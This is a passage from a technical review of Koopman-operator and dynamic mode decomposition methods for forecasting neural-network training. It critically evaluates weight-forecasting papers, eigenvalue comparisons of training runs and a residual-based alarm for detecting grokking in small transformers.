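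They did not compare their method with the next simplest forecast, a straight line through each weight's recent values. This would have been a strong baseline, since they report that the weights' paths in these runs were "largely straight lines" by the time forecasting began. A straight line also works well when a path bends slightly. For example, if a weight closes 0.001% of the remaining distance to its final value at every step, it covers 13.9% of the original distance in 15,000 steps, while a straight line along its initial slope predicts 15%.

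When weights move in a straight line, the Koopman fit gives the same forecast as extending that line. Suppose the weights into a node follow w(t) = a + bt, where a and b are vectors. A matrix that leaves b unchanged and maps a to a + b turns each snapshot exactly into the next. Its only eigenvalue on the span of a and b is 1. Dogra and Redman argue that their method does more than fit lines, because it also tracked curved paths in the digit classifier. That is a fair point, but only comparing its errors with those of a line fit would show how much the matrices added.

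### Short jumps on a larger network

Tano, Portwood and Ragusa (2020), in *Accelerating training in artificial neural networks with dynamic mode decomposition*, made much shorter forecasts and corrected them often. Their network has about 2.9 million weights and predicts the concentration of an air pollutant at 2,670 points from six inputs. They ran the Adam optimizer for 14 steps, fitted DMD to the 14 snapshots of each layer's weights, used the fitted model to forecast the weights 55 steps ahead, loaded the forecast into the network, and repeated the cycle from there. They chose 14 and 55 by trying many combinations on the same problem. Forecasting further ahead helped up to a point and then did harm, regardless of how many snapshots they used in the fit.

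After 3,000 epochs, the error was about 100 times lower with the jumps than without them, on both the training simulations and the held-out test simulations. But training took 1.41 times as long. Without the jumps, that extra time would have allowed about 1,200 more epochs, and Tano and colleagues do not report how low the error would then have been. They attribute much of the delay to copying weights in and out of the software, and calculate that an efficient version would take only 1.07 times as long as training without jumps. The jumps became less useful as the error shrank.

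A jump counted as good in this study if it lowered the error, whether or not training would have taken the weights to the same place. A poor forecast can therefore pass this test. Dogra and Redman give an example with a tiny network of four inputs and two outputs. When they forecast each weight separately, the weights grew or shrank exponentially, faster than in real training. The network still reached its best performance sooner than with ordinary training, because the weights only had to cross a threshold and it didn't matter how far past it they went.

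### Using the eigenvalues to decide when to stop

The third group, Manojlović, Fonoberova and colleagues (2020), used eigenvalues instead of forecasting weights. In *Applications of Koopman Mode Analysis to Neural Networks*, they trained a small convolutional network on MNIST for 1,000 epochs from three kinds of random starting weights. They fitted one Koopman model to the training loss with delay embedding and another to the full list of weights, using the first 40 or 50 epochs, then 100, then 500. As they included more epochs, important eigenvalues appeared close to 1. They interpret this as a sign that training is approaching a resting point, and propose it as a signal to stop before the network memorizes its training data. The test loss did rise late in training for two of the three kinds of starting weights.

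This is a weak signal for stopping. If the weights settle at nonzero values, their path is the sum of those constant values and a part that decays to zero, and the constant part requires an eigenvalue of 1. A longer record contains more of the plateau, so such eigenvalues become more prominent in any run that levels off, whether or not the network has begun to memorize. Manojlović and colleagues set no threshold and did not compare the signal with the usual practice of stopping when the loss on held-out data rises. They also hoped to detect bad starting weights early, but they drew the same conclusions from the eigenvalues for all three kinds of starting weights, even though one kind led to a clearly higher test loss.

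Manojlović and colleagues developed their method for choosing a model's depth on hierarchical support vector regression, which adds up layers of bell-shaped functions from broad to narrow. The method finds the frequencies in the data, using either a Fourier transform or DMD, and counts the layers needed to span them. For the function x + sin(2πx⁴), the Fourier transform led to seven layers and DMD to one, with similar errors of 0.037 and 0.034. For x + x² + x³, DMD again led to one layer, with an error of 8, while the Fourier transform led to two, with an error of 0.14. Manojlović and colleagues hold that the same ideas apply to neural networks, and the seven-layer result guided their choice of nine hidden layers for a network that learned x + sin(2πx⁴) from noisy data. However, that experiment compared loss functions rather than depths.

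Pruning worked better. After 100 epochs, Manojlović and colleagues rebuilt the weights from the mode with eigenvalue 1 and any stronger modes, then permanently set the smallest rebuilt weights to zero. This removed about 75% of the weights, and for two kinds of starting weights the pruned network performed as well as or better than the full one. They did not test the obvious alternative of removing the smallest current weights without a Koopman model. Mezić and colleagues describe another use of the eigenvalues, which is to compare one training run with another.

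### Forecasting a whole run

Each forecasting method from 2020 is local. Dogra and Redman's matrices apply only near a minimum, and those of Tano and colleagues apply only for a few steps ahead. In *Learning Linear Embeddings for Non-Linear Network Dynamics with Koopman Message Passing*, Yeh, Flood and colleagues (2023) tried to forecast an entire run from its starting weights. They trained one neural network to convert the weights into new observables, each of which evolves according to its own eigenvalue, and a second to convert the observables back into weights. Both are message-passing networks, which process each item together with its neighbours in a graph. For every task, they generated 10,000 complete training runs from random starting points, fitted their model on 8,000 and tested it on 1,000 others.

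On a small network that classifies wines, the forecast weights had a mean squared error of 0.0006, compared with 0.059 for DMD. On a small image classifier, the errors were 0.037 and 0.42. Across six tasks, the forecast weights reduced the loss 88% to 101% as much as real training did. However, these networks had only 50 to 300 weights, and fitting a forecaster took 8 to 24 hours, in addition to the thousands of training runs needed for its data. Yeh and colleagues say memory is the obstacle to forecasting larger networks.

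They also report that the forecast weights usually followed a different path from the real ones but reached a similar loss. The forecast paths often avoided instabilities that occurred in real training. This is useful if the aim is to train a network, but it is a serious fault in a warning system, which needs to predict those instabilities. Tano and colleagues saw a similar effect when their jumps damped the oscillations of the loss.

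### What sets the size of the speedup

Koopman forecasts have produced their largest speedups on quantum circuits, for reasons that mostly don't apply to neural networks. Finding a gradient on a quantum computer usually takes about two loss evaluations per adjustable parameter, while a forecast step needs only one, to check the result. *QuACK* (Luo, Dangovski and colleagues, 2022) alternates gradient steps with DMD forecasts and evaluates the loss at every forecast point. It continues from the one with the lowest loss, or from the last point reached by a gradient step if every forecast is worse, so a bad forecast can't raise the loss.

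They need this safeguard because a DMD forecast eventually becomes inaccurate. After many steps, the mode whose eigenvalue is largest in magnitude dominates, and the forecast decays to zero, oscillates or grows. Only an eigenvalue of exactly 1 would hold the parameters at their trained values, and a fit to data rarely gives one. After 1,000 steps, a mode with eigenvalue 0.999 shrinks to 37% of its starting size, and one with eigenvalue 1.001 grows to 2.7 times its starting size.

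The speedup depended strongly on how smooth the training was. It was more than 200-fold with a learning rate of 0.000005 and many more parameters than the task needed, and more than 10-fold with a rate of 0.002. With a rate of 0.01, where training was no longer smooth, the best results on three tasks ranged from 3.2-fold to 4.6-fold. The circuits also differed in other ways, so the learning rate is not the whole explanation. Luo and colleagues also show that if a forecast step makes no more progress than a real one, the speedup can't exceed the computation needed for a gradient step divided by the computation needed to evaluate the loss. For an ordinary neural network that ratio is small, because backpropagation computes the slopes for all the weights together.

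### Fitting networks of ordinary size

Brokman, Betser and Turjeman (2023), in *Enhancing Neural Training via a Correlated Dynamics Model*, applied Dogra and Redman's node-by-node fit to two CIFAR-10 image classifiers. One was a simple convolutional network trained on randomly flipped and cropped images, and the other was ResNet18, a standard network with about ten million weights, trained without flips or crops. They kept 10, 50 or 90 directions in the fit. The fitted weights never came close to the accuracy of the real ones, even though the task was only to reproduce training they had already recorded. They attribute the simple network's failure to the random flips and crops, which give the network different data in every epoch. The training rule therefore changes from epoch to epoch, and no single matrix can represent it.

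Their own method drops the linear rule. It sorts the weights into ten or fewer groups whose values rise and fall together, picks one real weight w_m from each group as a reference, and approximates every other weight w_i in the group as

w_i(t) ≈ a_i w_m(t) + b_i,

with constants a_i and b_i. Used during training, this raised ResNet18's accuracy from 90.9% to 92.4%. Much of the gain probably comes from smoothing, because a plain running average of the weights reached 92.2%. As a description of training, the method is compact and accurate, but it can't forecast, because it has no rule for where the reference weights will go next. Brokman and colleagues also tried training only the reference weights after a warm-up period, and that failed.

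### From Koopman models back to straight lines

Most later work on weight forecasting does not use the Koopman operator. Knyazev, Moudgil and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Training with Neuron Interaction and Nowcasting Networks*, train mostly with Adam and occasionally use a separate neural network to predict the weights a short way ahead. This sped up training by up to 50% on image and language tasks. *Less is More* (2025) aims to forecast over many more steps with a one-layer predictor. In *GradReason* (2026), a language-model agent examines a training run and constructs weight updates to replace whole epochs. One method the agents chose, averaging weights along the training path, involves no forecasting.

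Recent work still fits Koopman models to the weights of small networks. *Koopman Operator Identification of Model Parameter Trajectories for Temporal Domain Generalization (KOMET)* (2026) fits a Koopman model to the weights of a two-layer network that is retrained repeatedly as its data change. The forecasts became accurate only after weight decay, a penalty that pulls every weight towards zero, was added to the training. This cut the share of the weights' movement due to steady drift from 99.5% to 3.4%. A developer who wants warnings about an existing training recipe usually can't change the recipe to suit the forecast.

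Weight forecasting has reached a larger scale with language models, where straight-line extrapolation has worked surprisingly well. These results come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a rank-1 part, a matrix whose rows are all multiples of a single row, dominates the change in each weight matrix. Keeping only the rank-1 part preserves over 99% of the gain in reasoning performance, and this part grows almost linearly during training. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) uses this pattern to forecast later weights. For each weight matrix, the method subtracts the starting values from the early checkpoints, finds the single direction that accounts for most of the change, fits a straight line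 to the progress along it, and extends the line to a later step.

One can also extrapolate a model's outputs directly. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) takes the scores that two checkpoints give to each possible next token and extends the line through them. On four mathematics and programming benchmarks, the extrapolated model averaged 0.467, against 0.448 for the model from real training. Extrapolation is therefore a good way to improve a model, but it overestimated the results of real training on every benchmark. The paper suggests that extrapolation avoids the instability of late training, but a warning system would need to predict that instability.

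### From a weight forecast to a behaviour forecast

How much a small error in the weights affects the loss depends on the error's direction. Near a minimum, an error of size ε in a direction with curvature h raises the loss by about ½hε². With ε = 0.1, the loss rises by 0.00005 in a direction of curvature 0.01, and by 1 in a direction of curvature 200, the sharpness that one of Cohen and colleagues' runs reached. An average error over all the weights does not distinguish these cases. The weights also swing back and forth along the sharp directions, and a smooth forecast reproduces those swings worst.

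Small errors can add up within a single node, too. Suppose a node has 1,000 inputs of size 1 and the forecast of each incoming weight is off by 0.001. The node's total is typically off by about 0.03 if the errors have random signs, but by 1 if they all have the same sign. A forecast that systematically overestimates how far weights will move produces errors of the same sign.

Large weight errors can also be harmless. Swapping two hidden nodes, along with all their connections, changes many weights but leaves every output the same. Yeh and colleagues varied the number of observables in their model for an image classifier with 194 weights. The error of the forecast weights was 0.039 with 128 observables and 0.081 with 32. In both cases the forecast weights gave just over 100% of the loss reduction from real training, so weight error and loss need separate tests.

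Matching the loss is still not enough to predict behaviour. The loss is an average over many examples, so a model's answer to one question can change with almost no effect on it. For example, if a language model gives one answer a probability of 50.1% and another 49.9%, a tiny change in the weights can reverse their order. A harmful response to rare prompts can also appear or disappear with almost no effect on the loss. A proper test would load the forecast weights into the network, run it on the prompts of interest, and compare its answers with those of the model from real training. Repeating the test with unchanged weights and with weights extrapolated in a straight line would show whether the Koopman model adds anything.

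Some researchers avoid the problem by forecasting performance directly. *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training* (2026) predicts a network's later accuracy from its current weights and, optionally, its earlier ones, and uses the predictions to decide which of many runs to continue. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) forecasts language models' performance on various tasks from the probabilities they assign to individual tokens. Its predictor learned from 144 combinations of model size and training data, with models ranging from 90 million to one billion parameters. Its errors stayed well below those of standard learning-curve formulas as it forecast further ahead. Both methods learn from many completed runs. Because they predict overall scores, neither would reveal a change confined to a few kinds of prompt.

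## Comparing training runs by their Koopman eigenvalues

A warning system could check whether a new run changes over time in the same way as earlier runs that went well, without forecasting its weights. Comparing the weights directly doesn't work, because swapping hidden nodes changes the weights but not the outputs. Comparing losses is too coarse, because the loss also depends on a network's size and its random starting weights. Koopman eigenvalues describe how a run changes over time, and reordering the nodes doesn't change them. *Identifying Equivalent Training Dynamics* (Redman, Bello-Rivas and colleagues, 2023; NeurIPS 2024) uses them to judge whether two training runs are equivalent.

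### When two systems count as the same

Their standard of equivalence is topological conjugacy. Two rules T₁ and T₂ are topologically conjugate if some invertible map h, continuous in both directions, satisfies

h(T₁(x)) = T₂(h(x))

for every state x. Taking a step with the first rule and then translating the result with h gives the same state as translating first and then taking a step with the second rule. The map is a change of coordinates that carries every trajectory of one system onto a trajectory of the other.

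Nobody knows how to search for h directly between two neural networks, but eigenvalues offer an indirect test. Suppose φ is an eigenfunction of the second system with eigenvalue λ. Then φ(h(x)) is an observable of the first system, and its value one step later is

φ(h(T₁(x))) = φ(T₂(h(x))) = λφ(h(x)).

So λ is also an eigenvalue of the first system, and the inverse of h gives the same result in the other direction. Mezić (2017), in *Koopman Operator Spectrum and Data Analysis*, sets out this argument and recalls von Neumann and Kolmogorov's finding that equal spectra do not, in general, guarantee conjugacy. Their counterexamples had spectra that a list of separate eigenvalues can't describe. For systems that settle to a stable resting point, Redman and colleagues rely on a later theorem of Mezić's and treat equal eigenvalues as equivalent to conjugacy.

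### Smooth and merely continuous changes of coordinates

Gradient descent on the loss ½w² gives w′ = 0.9w at a learning rate of 0.1. At a learning rate of 0.2, with the weight renamed v, it gives v′ = 0.8v. The leading eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.8, so the test classifies the two rules as different systems. But they are topologically conjugate, because the map v = sign(w)|w|^2.118 converts the first rule into the second and is invertible and continuous in both directions. When w shrinks to 0.9w, v is multiplied by 0.9^2.118, which is about 0.8. *Topological conjugacy classes of affine maps* (Budnytska, 2008) gives the general form of this map, which relates any two rules x′ = ax with a between 0 and 1.

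This is consistent with the proof above because the list of eigenvalues depends on which observables we allow. The function sign(w)|w|^2.118 is an eigenfunction of the first rule, with eigenvalue 0.8, and other positive powers give the remaining numbers between 0 and 1. If we allow all continuous observables, both rules have all these eigenvalues, so comparing them is pointless. If we allow only smooth observables with a nonzero slope at the resting point, the first rule has only 0.9 and the second only 0.8. Kvalheim and Revzen (2019), in *Existence and uniqueness of global Koopman eigenfunctions for stable fixed points*, prove conditions under which such eigenfunctions exist and are unique.

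No change of coordinates h that is differentiable in both directions turns one rule into the other. Differentiating both sides of h(0.9w) = 0.8h(w) at zero gives 0.9h′(0) = 0.8h′(0), so h′(0) = 0 and the inverse of h can't have a finite slope at zero. *Normal forms, differentiable conjugacies and elementary bifurcations of maps* (Glendinning and Simpson, 2022) explains that such a change of coordinates always preserves the slope of a one-variable rule at a resting point. Different leading eigenvalues therefore rule out a change of coordinates that is differentiable in both directions, but not every continuous one.

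Redman and colleagues do not discuss this gap. They describe h as smooth but formally define it as only continuous, and for linear systems they consider only changes of coordinates given by a matrix. *Algorithmic (Semi-)Conjugacy via Koopman Operator Theory* (Redman, Fonoberova and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper from the same group, requires h to be smooth. The later results make sense if h must be smooth there too, so that "non-conjugate" means that no smooth change of coordinates exists.

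The smooth version is also more useful, because continuous changes of coordinates preserve the number of growing and decaying modes but not their rates, so they would treat most runs that settle down as equivalent. However, the smooth version can be too strict. In the example, doubling the learning rate makes a run count as different, although the weight reaches the same place about twice as fast.

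### From recorded weights to a distance

Redman and colleagues record only the weights between the last hidden layer and the outputs, which leaves fewer weights to track. They argue that these weights determine how earlier layers change, because backpropagation passes the error through them. This is only partly true, because the updates to earlier layers also depend on those layers' own weights. Delay embedding may recover some of the missing information.

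One run gives few snapshots, and runs from unrelated starting points may head for different minima. Redman and colleagues had seen the effect of different minima in 2022, when they compared two equivalent optimizers on −cos(x), a function with many minima, and the eigenvalues agreed for some pairs of starting points but not others. For neural networks, they therefore draw a random set of starting weights, make nine copies with random changes of about 0.1%, train all ten networks on the same batches in the same order, and pool the records. They then repeat this from new random starts.

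Redman and colleagues fit the eigenvalues using DMD-RRR, a refined form of DMD that computes a residual for each mode, and keep ten modes. They compare two sets of eigenvalues using the Wasserstein distance, which pairs each eigenvalue in one set with one in the other so that the total distance between partners is as small as possible. This treats distances alike everywhere in the complex plane, which is questionable. Eigenvalues of 0.5 and 0.6 are 0.1 apart, but both make a disturbance halve within two steps. Eigenvalues of 0.99 and 0.999 are only 0.009 apart, but the halving times are 69 and 693 steps. Redman and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet say how much difference in behaviour a given distance represents.

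They use a randomized control to judge whether a distance is large. For each matched pair, they swap the two eigenvalues between the sets with probability one half. Once they have done this for every pair, they recompute the distance. They repeat the shuffle 100 times and report the share of shuffles in which the distance was at least as large as the original. They read a small share as evidence that the sets differ.

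This share is the fraction of shuffles that leave the total distance unchanged, so it is not an ordinary p-value. When partners trade places, the distance between them stays the same. The original pairing is therefore still available after every shuffle, and the new total can never exceed the true one. For example, the sets {0.90, 0.91} and {0.80, 0.81} have a total distance of 0.20. If 0.91 and 0.81 trade places, a better pairing reduces the total to 0.02. Sets in separate regions produce a low share, as intended. But eigenvalues that lie closer together than their estimation errors can also produce a low share, even if the systems are the same, so a share below 5% has no special meaning.

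### Optimizers, network widths and convolutional networks

Redman and colleagues first tested the comparison on a case with a known answer. Online mirror descent and online gradient descent have different update rules, but for one choice of settings the map x = e^u turns the variables u of gradient descent into the variables x of mirror descent. They ran both optimizers for 100 steps from 25 starting points on a function of two variables. The eigenvalues of the two optimizers were all real and positive and overlapped closely, while the bisection method, which repeatedly halves an interval, had complex eigenvalues. Gradient descent at a different learning rate would have been a harder contrast than bisection, which visibly jumps back and forth.

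In the second experiment, Redman and colleagues trained networks with a single hidden layer of 5, 10 or 40 nodes on MNIST for one epoch, using 25 random starts per width. Wider networks reached a lower loss, and the researchers wanted to know whether they also trained differently. The eigenvalues for widths 5 and 40 did not overlap, while those for widths 10 and 40 were closer. They conclude that going from 10 nodes to 40 mainly adds capacity, whereas the narrowest networks train differently. The pattern also held with another activation function.

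The shuffle control is inconclusive because neither comparison reached significance, although a separate test on the distances from all 25 starts did. The number of delays also varied with network width, from 64 for width 5 to 32 for width 10 and 8 for width 40, to keep the delay vectors at similar lengths. With only ten modes and noisy data, this difference can itself affect the eigenvalues. Networks of different widths also have different numbers of weights, and no continuous invertible map exists between spaces of different dimensions, so their training dynamics cannot be strictly conjugate. The experiment compares only their leading modes.

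In the third experiment, Redman and colleagues looked for changes within a run. They trained two convolutional networks, LeNet on MNIST and the larger ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, and fitted separate eigenvalues to each 100-step window of the first epoch. In both networks, the first window differed most from the others, and the eigenvalues changed little after about 700 steps. This matches a timeline that Jonathan Frankle and colleagues drew up in 2020 from simpler measurements, such as the loss and gradient size. The eigenvalues also showed that ResNet-20 changed more than LeNet between steps 100 and 700. The two networks differed in the first four windows, which Redman and colleagues attribute to architecture, but the networks were trained on different images, so the data could equally be the cause.

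| Comparison | Shuffles at least as far apart as the true sets | Conclusion of Redman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror descent and gradient descent | 25% | Equivalent |
| Bisection and either of these | 0% | Different |
| Widths 10 and 40 | 81% | Similar |
| Widths 5 and 40 | 55% | Different |
| LeNet and ResNet-20, first four windows | 2%, 2%, 0%, 4% | Different |

The optimizers known to be equivalent scored lower than the widths that Redman and colleagues call different. The control can identify extreme cases, but it gives no consistent threshold for separating equivalent training runs from different ones.

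### Transformers that do and do not grok

The fourth experiment comes closest to a warning. Redman and colleagues trained small transformers, with one layer and four attention heads, on modular addition, which means finding the remainder when a sum is divided by a fixed number. Networks trained in the ordinary way grokked, meaning they fitted the training examples first and generalized much later. In a second group, the training code held the overall size of the weights constant. These networks' accuracy on training and test examples rose at about the same time, so they did not grok.

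Redman and colleagues compared constrained networks with networks that later grokked, using 20 random starts for each group and ten slightly different copies of each start. They reduced more than 65,000 weights to ten combinations, added 32 delays and estimated the eigenvalues from the first 100 training steps. The constrained networks had a complex pair of eigenvalues on the unit circle, while the networks that later grokked had a pair outside it.

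The eigenvalues therefore differed before test accuracy rose in the networks that grokked. In those 100 steps the two groups had almost the same test loss, but their training losses differed. Redman and colleagues repeated the analysis with the first 200 steps of constrained training, where the training losses were closer but still not equal, and found the same difference in eigenvalues. This makes it less likely that the eigenvalues merely reflect progress on the training data. But it doesn't show that they are a better early signal than training loss, which also separated the groups within 100 steps.

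A more serious problem is that all the networks that grokked had unconstrained weights and all the others had constrained ones. The constraint changes the training rule. It also stops the weights from growing overall, so the lack of a growing mode may result directly from the constraint and have nothing to do with grokking. A fair test would use the same training rule for every run and vary something else, such as the amount of training data, so that some runs grok and others don't.

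If the estimates were exact, no continuous change of coordinates, even one that is not smooth, could remove the difference between a pair of eigenvalues on the unit circle and a pair outside it. But with 32 delays, 100 steps give fewer than 70 vectors per run, and weights that speed up over a short stretch can produce an eigenvalue above 1 even if they settle later. The theorem about stable resting points also does not cover systems with growing modes. Redman and colleagues report no shuffle figure for this comparison. They suggest that grokking may be identifiable in advance, but they set no threshold and did not classify new runs, so the experiment provides no false-positive rate.

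### Checking a new run against good ones

The same comparison could test a new run. Suppose a developer has 25 good runs of one training recipe and fits eigenvalues to the same early window of each good run and of the new one. The developer then calculates the average distance between each run's eigenvalues and those of the other 25. If the new run is also good, each of the 26 is equally likely to have the largest average. An alarm that fires when the new run ranks first therefore has a false-positive rate of one in 26, or 3.8%. Lowering the rate to 1% takes 99 good runs. Measuring the share of failures that the alarm catches would require runs that are known to have failed.

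Redman and colleagues have already measured part of what this requires by calculating the distances between the eigenvalues of all pairs of their 25 networks of width 40. Some pairs had nearly identical eigenvalues, but the typical distance was about the same as that between networks of width 10 and width 40. A network with a quarter of the intended hidden nodes would therefore probably pass the check, although its higher loss would reveal the problem. Their procedure also pools ten copies of each run, which would be expensive for a large model.

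Two training runs can have the same Koopman eigenvalues even if only one produces a model that behaves well. Suppose one network learns from correctly labelled digits and another learns from the same images with the labels 3 and 8 swapped throughout. Swapping the output nodes for 3 and 8 turns one training rule exactly into the other, so the eigenvalues are identical, but the second network learns to classify a 3 as an 8.

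Redman and colleagues compared groups of finished runs but did not test new runs against a reference set. *Shedding Light on the Blackbox* (Redman, 2025) lists other uses of Koopman models in pruning, learning better optimizers and studying recurrent networks, but does not mention testing new runs in this way.

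## Detecting grokking before test accuracy rises

A developer monitoring a single run needs an alarm that works during the run, and needs to know how often it gives false alarms. In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) built such an alarm from Hankel-DMD and counted both its successes and its false alarms.

### Grokking on modular addition

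Alethea Power and colleagues first reported grokking in 2022, in small transformers learning arithmetic tables. A common task is addition modulo 97 on pairs of numbers between 0 and 96. The network trains on some of the 9,409 possible pairs and is tested on the rest. In a typical run, it gets nearly all the training pairs right within about 500 steps. Test accuracy stays near chance for thousands more steps, then climbs to almost 100%.

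Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed trained networks in 2023 and found that they add numbers by converting them into sines and cosines, much like turning a dial with 97 positions. This mechanism develops gradually while test accuracy is still flat, so a sensitive measurement could in principle detect it. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights, usually speeds up its development.

Grokking is a phase change that the training loss does not reveal in advance, though it is an improvement rather than a failure. A false alarm here means an alarm in a run that does not grok before training ends.

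### From log-probabilities to an alarm

Wang and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on 40% of the pairs for up to 6,000 steps, at five strengths of weight decay. They processed each run as follows:

1. Every two steps, compute the log-probability that the network gives to the correct answer on each of 100 fixed training examples.
2. Reduce these 100 numbers to 19 quantiles. The 5% quantile is the value that 5% of the examples fall below, and the others follow at intervals of 5%, up to 95%.
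3. Stack successive sets of quantiles by delay embedding.
4. Cut the run into windows of 500 steps, fit DMD to the vectors in each window and keep ten modes.
5. Starting from the window's first vector, let the ten modes generate the rest of the window. The residual is the size of the error divided by the size of the data, so it is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for a model that outputs only zeros.
6. Raise an alarm if the residual is more than ten times the run's baseline in two successive windows.

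The quantiles hold more information than the average loss. A network that is certain about half of the examples and wrong about the others can have the same average loss as one that is moderately unsure about all of them, but different quantiles. The method also needs no test examples.

Each window gets its own fit, so the residual rises only when ten modes cannot describe the movement within that window. How informative the residual is depends on the number of stacked sets, which Wang and colleagues give as 4 in one place and 32 in another. With 32, each vector has 608 numbers, but a window contains only 219 vectors. Tu and colleagues' result implies that a fit that kept every mode would then almost always be exact, so the residual would measure only the error from dropping all but ten modes. With 4, each vector has 76 numbers and this problem does not arise.

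Dividing the residual by the magnitude of the data makes it sensitive to tiny changes once a network has memorized its training examples, because their log-probabilities are then close to zero. For example, if the probability of a correct answer falls from 99.9% to 99.8%, its log-probability doubles. This may be one reason the residual also rises in networks that have memorized the examples and do not grok.

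The alarm depends heavily on the baseline, which Wang and colleagues describe only as "a per-run residual baseline", without a formula. If it comes from the run's early windows, the alarm could work during training. If it is an average over the whole run, it includes windows from after the transition, so nobody could have computed it at the time of the alarm, and the reported lead times are not forecasts. The rule also works only if the baseline is very low. In runs with a weight decay of 1, the residual peaked at 0.625 on average, so a baseline above 0.0625 would keep a run with that peak from triggering the alarm.

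### The test on new seeds

For the main test, Wang and colleagues used random seeds they had set aside. They left out the runs with a weight decay of 2, which generalized early without a long delay. Of the remaining runs, five grokked and twelve did not. The alarm fired before grokking in four of the five, a true-positive rate of 80%. It also fired in six of the twelve others, a false-positive rate of 50%. With so few runs, both rates are very uncertain. The 95% intervals are 28% to 99.5% for the true-positive rate and 21% to 79% for the false-positive rate.

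The alarm came in time in four of the five grokking runs, with a median lead time of 1,068 steps (interval 142 to 2,426). In the fifth run it came too late, and including that run reduces the median to 574 steps.

Ten alarms were either early or false, and four of them (40%) were right. An alarm that fired in every run would have been right 29% of the time, because 5 of the 17 runs grokked. The last column of the table applies the earlier formula to a setting where only 1% of runs change.

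| Residual needed for an alarm | Grokking runs caught in advance | False alarms | Alarms that were right | Alarms right if 1% of runs grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times the baseline, in one window | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 31% | 1.1% |
| 10 times the baseline, in two successive windows | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 40% | 1.6% |
| 20 times the baseline, in one window | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | 40% | 1.6% |

The share of runs that grok can vary greatly between setups. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), a network of 12,000 weights trained on addition modulo 10 grokked in 20% of runs without weight decay, 90% at a weight decay of 0.1 and 0% at 1.0. If Wang and colleagues' alarm kept the same detection and false-alarm rates, 29% of its alarms would be correct without weight decay and 94% at a weight decay of 0.1.

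The AUROC was 0.93, with an interval from 0.75 to 1.00. The grokking run had the higher score in 56 of the 60 possible pairings of a run that grokked with one that did not. The AUROC probably doesn't measure advance warning, though it looks much better than the alarm's results. The strictest rule in the table missed three grokking runs and fired in three runs that did not grok. If that rule were a threshold on the score behind the AUROC, each missed run would rank below each false alarm. Those nine wrong pairs would make the AUROC at most 0.85, not 0.93. The most likely explanation is that the AUROC counts a high residual at any time, even after grokking, while an alarm counts only if it comes before grokking.

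In a subset of runs with a weight decay of 1, test accuracy reached 99% at step 3,387 on average, but the residual didn't peak until around step 4,374. A useful warning therefore has to come from the early part of the residual's rise.

Wang and colleagues date grokking from the first step at which test accuracy reaches 99%, so an alarm that counts as early may still fire after test accuracy has started to rise. A developer with test examples might already have seen the rise by then. They did not include an obvious comparison, an alarm that fires when test accuracy passes, say, 20%.

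The alarm never fired on another set of sixteen seeds, which Wang and colleagues had used earlier in the study, although five of those runs grokked. Over both sets, it caught four of the ten runs that grokked and fired in six of the 23 that did not. Wang and colleagues set the tenfold threshold by a rule of thumb rather than by tuning it, so the main result does not come from choosing the best threshold afterwards. But the earlier set shows that the threshold does not carry over reliably even between seeds of the same experiment.

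The rule's success also depends on the observable. In four grokking runs, it fired every time on log-probabilities, but only twice before grokking. It never fired before grokking on the network's raw output scores, and it never fired at all on hidden states (the network's internal activations). Wang and colleagues attribute the failure on hidden states to their method, which suits lists of single numbers better than vectors with about 1,900 entries, so the hidden states may still contain an early signal. The rule also fired on modular multiplication, though with a shorter lead, but it failed in some variants of the addition task, including one that used half of the pairs for training.

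### Weight decay and weight norm as simpler signals

The runs that grokked differed from the others mainly in their weight decay. With a weight decay of 1, they usually grokked around step 3,400. Without weight decay, some seeds took more than 500,000 steps. A developer could therefore have sorted most of the runs correctly from their settings before training began. Redman and colleagues' transformer experiment has a similar weakness, since all their non-grokking networks had constrained weights. Weight decay also decided the outcome in *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) among networks trained in the ordinary way with Adam. Every run with weight decay that could fit the training data grokked, and no run without it generalized in the time allowed. A measurement at epoch 300 was less useful, because no single threshold on it separated the runs that grokked from the rest in a group with altered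 learning rules.

Grokking can occur very late without weight decay, so a run that has not generalized by step 6,000 may still do so later. Some of the six false alarms could therefore have been premature rather than wrong, although a warning several hundred thousand steps early would be of little use.

Weight decay affects the weight norm, the overall size of the weights. Wang and colleagues compared the norm with the residual on a shared pool of 22 runs, scoring each run by the signal's highest value. The AUROC was 0.98 for the norm, 0.99 for its rate of change and 0.41 for the residual. An AUROC below 0.5 means the residual usually peaked higher in runs that did not grok. In their main set of runs, the residual's average peak was also higher without weight decay (0.78) than at a weight decay of 1 (0.625).

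The norm classified whole runs well but did worse as an alarm during training. Wang and colleagues set a threshold for each signal so that it would fire in about half of the non-grokking runs in the older set of seeds, then applied it to four grokking runs and five others with new seeds. The residual fired in three of the four grokking runs, with a median lead of 273.5 steps, while the norm never fired. Wang and colleagues note that the norm might do better with a threshold suited to its own range.

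The Hankel-DMD fit captured some real structure. Wang and colleagues held back part of each window and used the fit to predict it one step ahead. At a weight decay of 1, the relative error was 0.28, compared with 0.38 for a forecast of no change. Without weight decay, the errors were 0.31 and 0.65. Beating this simplest baseline does not show whether the fit's residual can warn of grokking.

### Fragile windows and a failed intervention

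A high residual may indicate that a run is fragile, even if it is a poor alarm. Wang and colleagues took runs with a weight decay of 1, changed the weights at random by 0.5% or 1%, and compared the accuracy over the next 1,000 steps with that of the undisturbed run. The average gap was about three times as large when they made the change in a high-residual window as in a low-residual one (9.0 versus 2.9 percentage points for 1% changes, and 10.7 versus 3.4 for 0.5% changes). But each average comes from only four or five runs, and the 1% changes produced slightly smaller gaps than the 0.5% changes, which suggests considerable noise.

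To test whether the residual merely reflects the weight norm, they sorted the same experiments by norm. Windows with a high norm had an average gap of 4.6 points and those with a low norm 11.2, the reverse of the pattern for the residual. They conclude that the residual is not just a substitute for the norm, but this conclusion is weaker than it seems because the two tend to move in opposite directions during these runs. Low-norm windows were 2.4 times as fragile as high-norm ones, and the corresponding ratio for a high residual in this comparison was 3.8, so a low norm identified fragile windows almost as well as a high residual.

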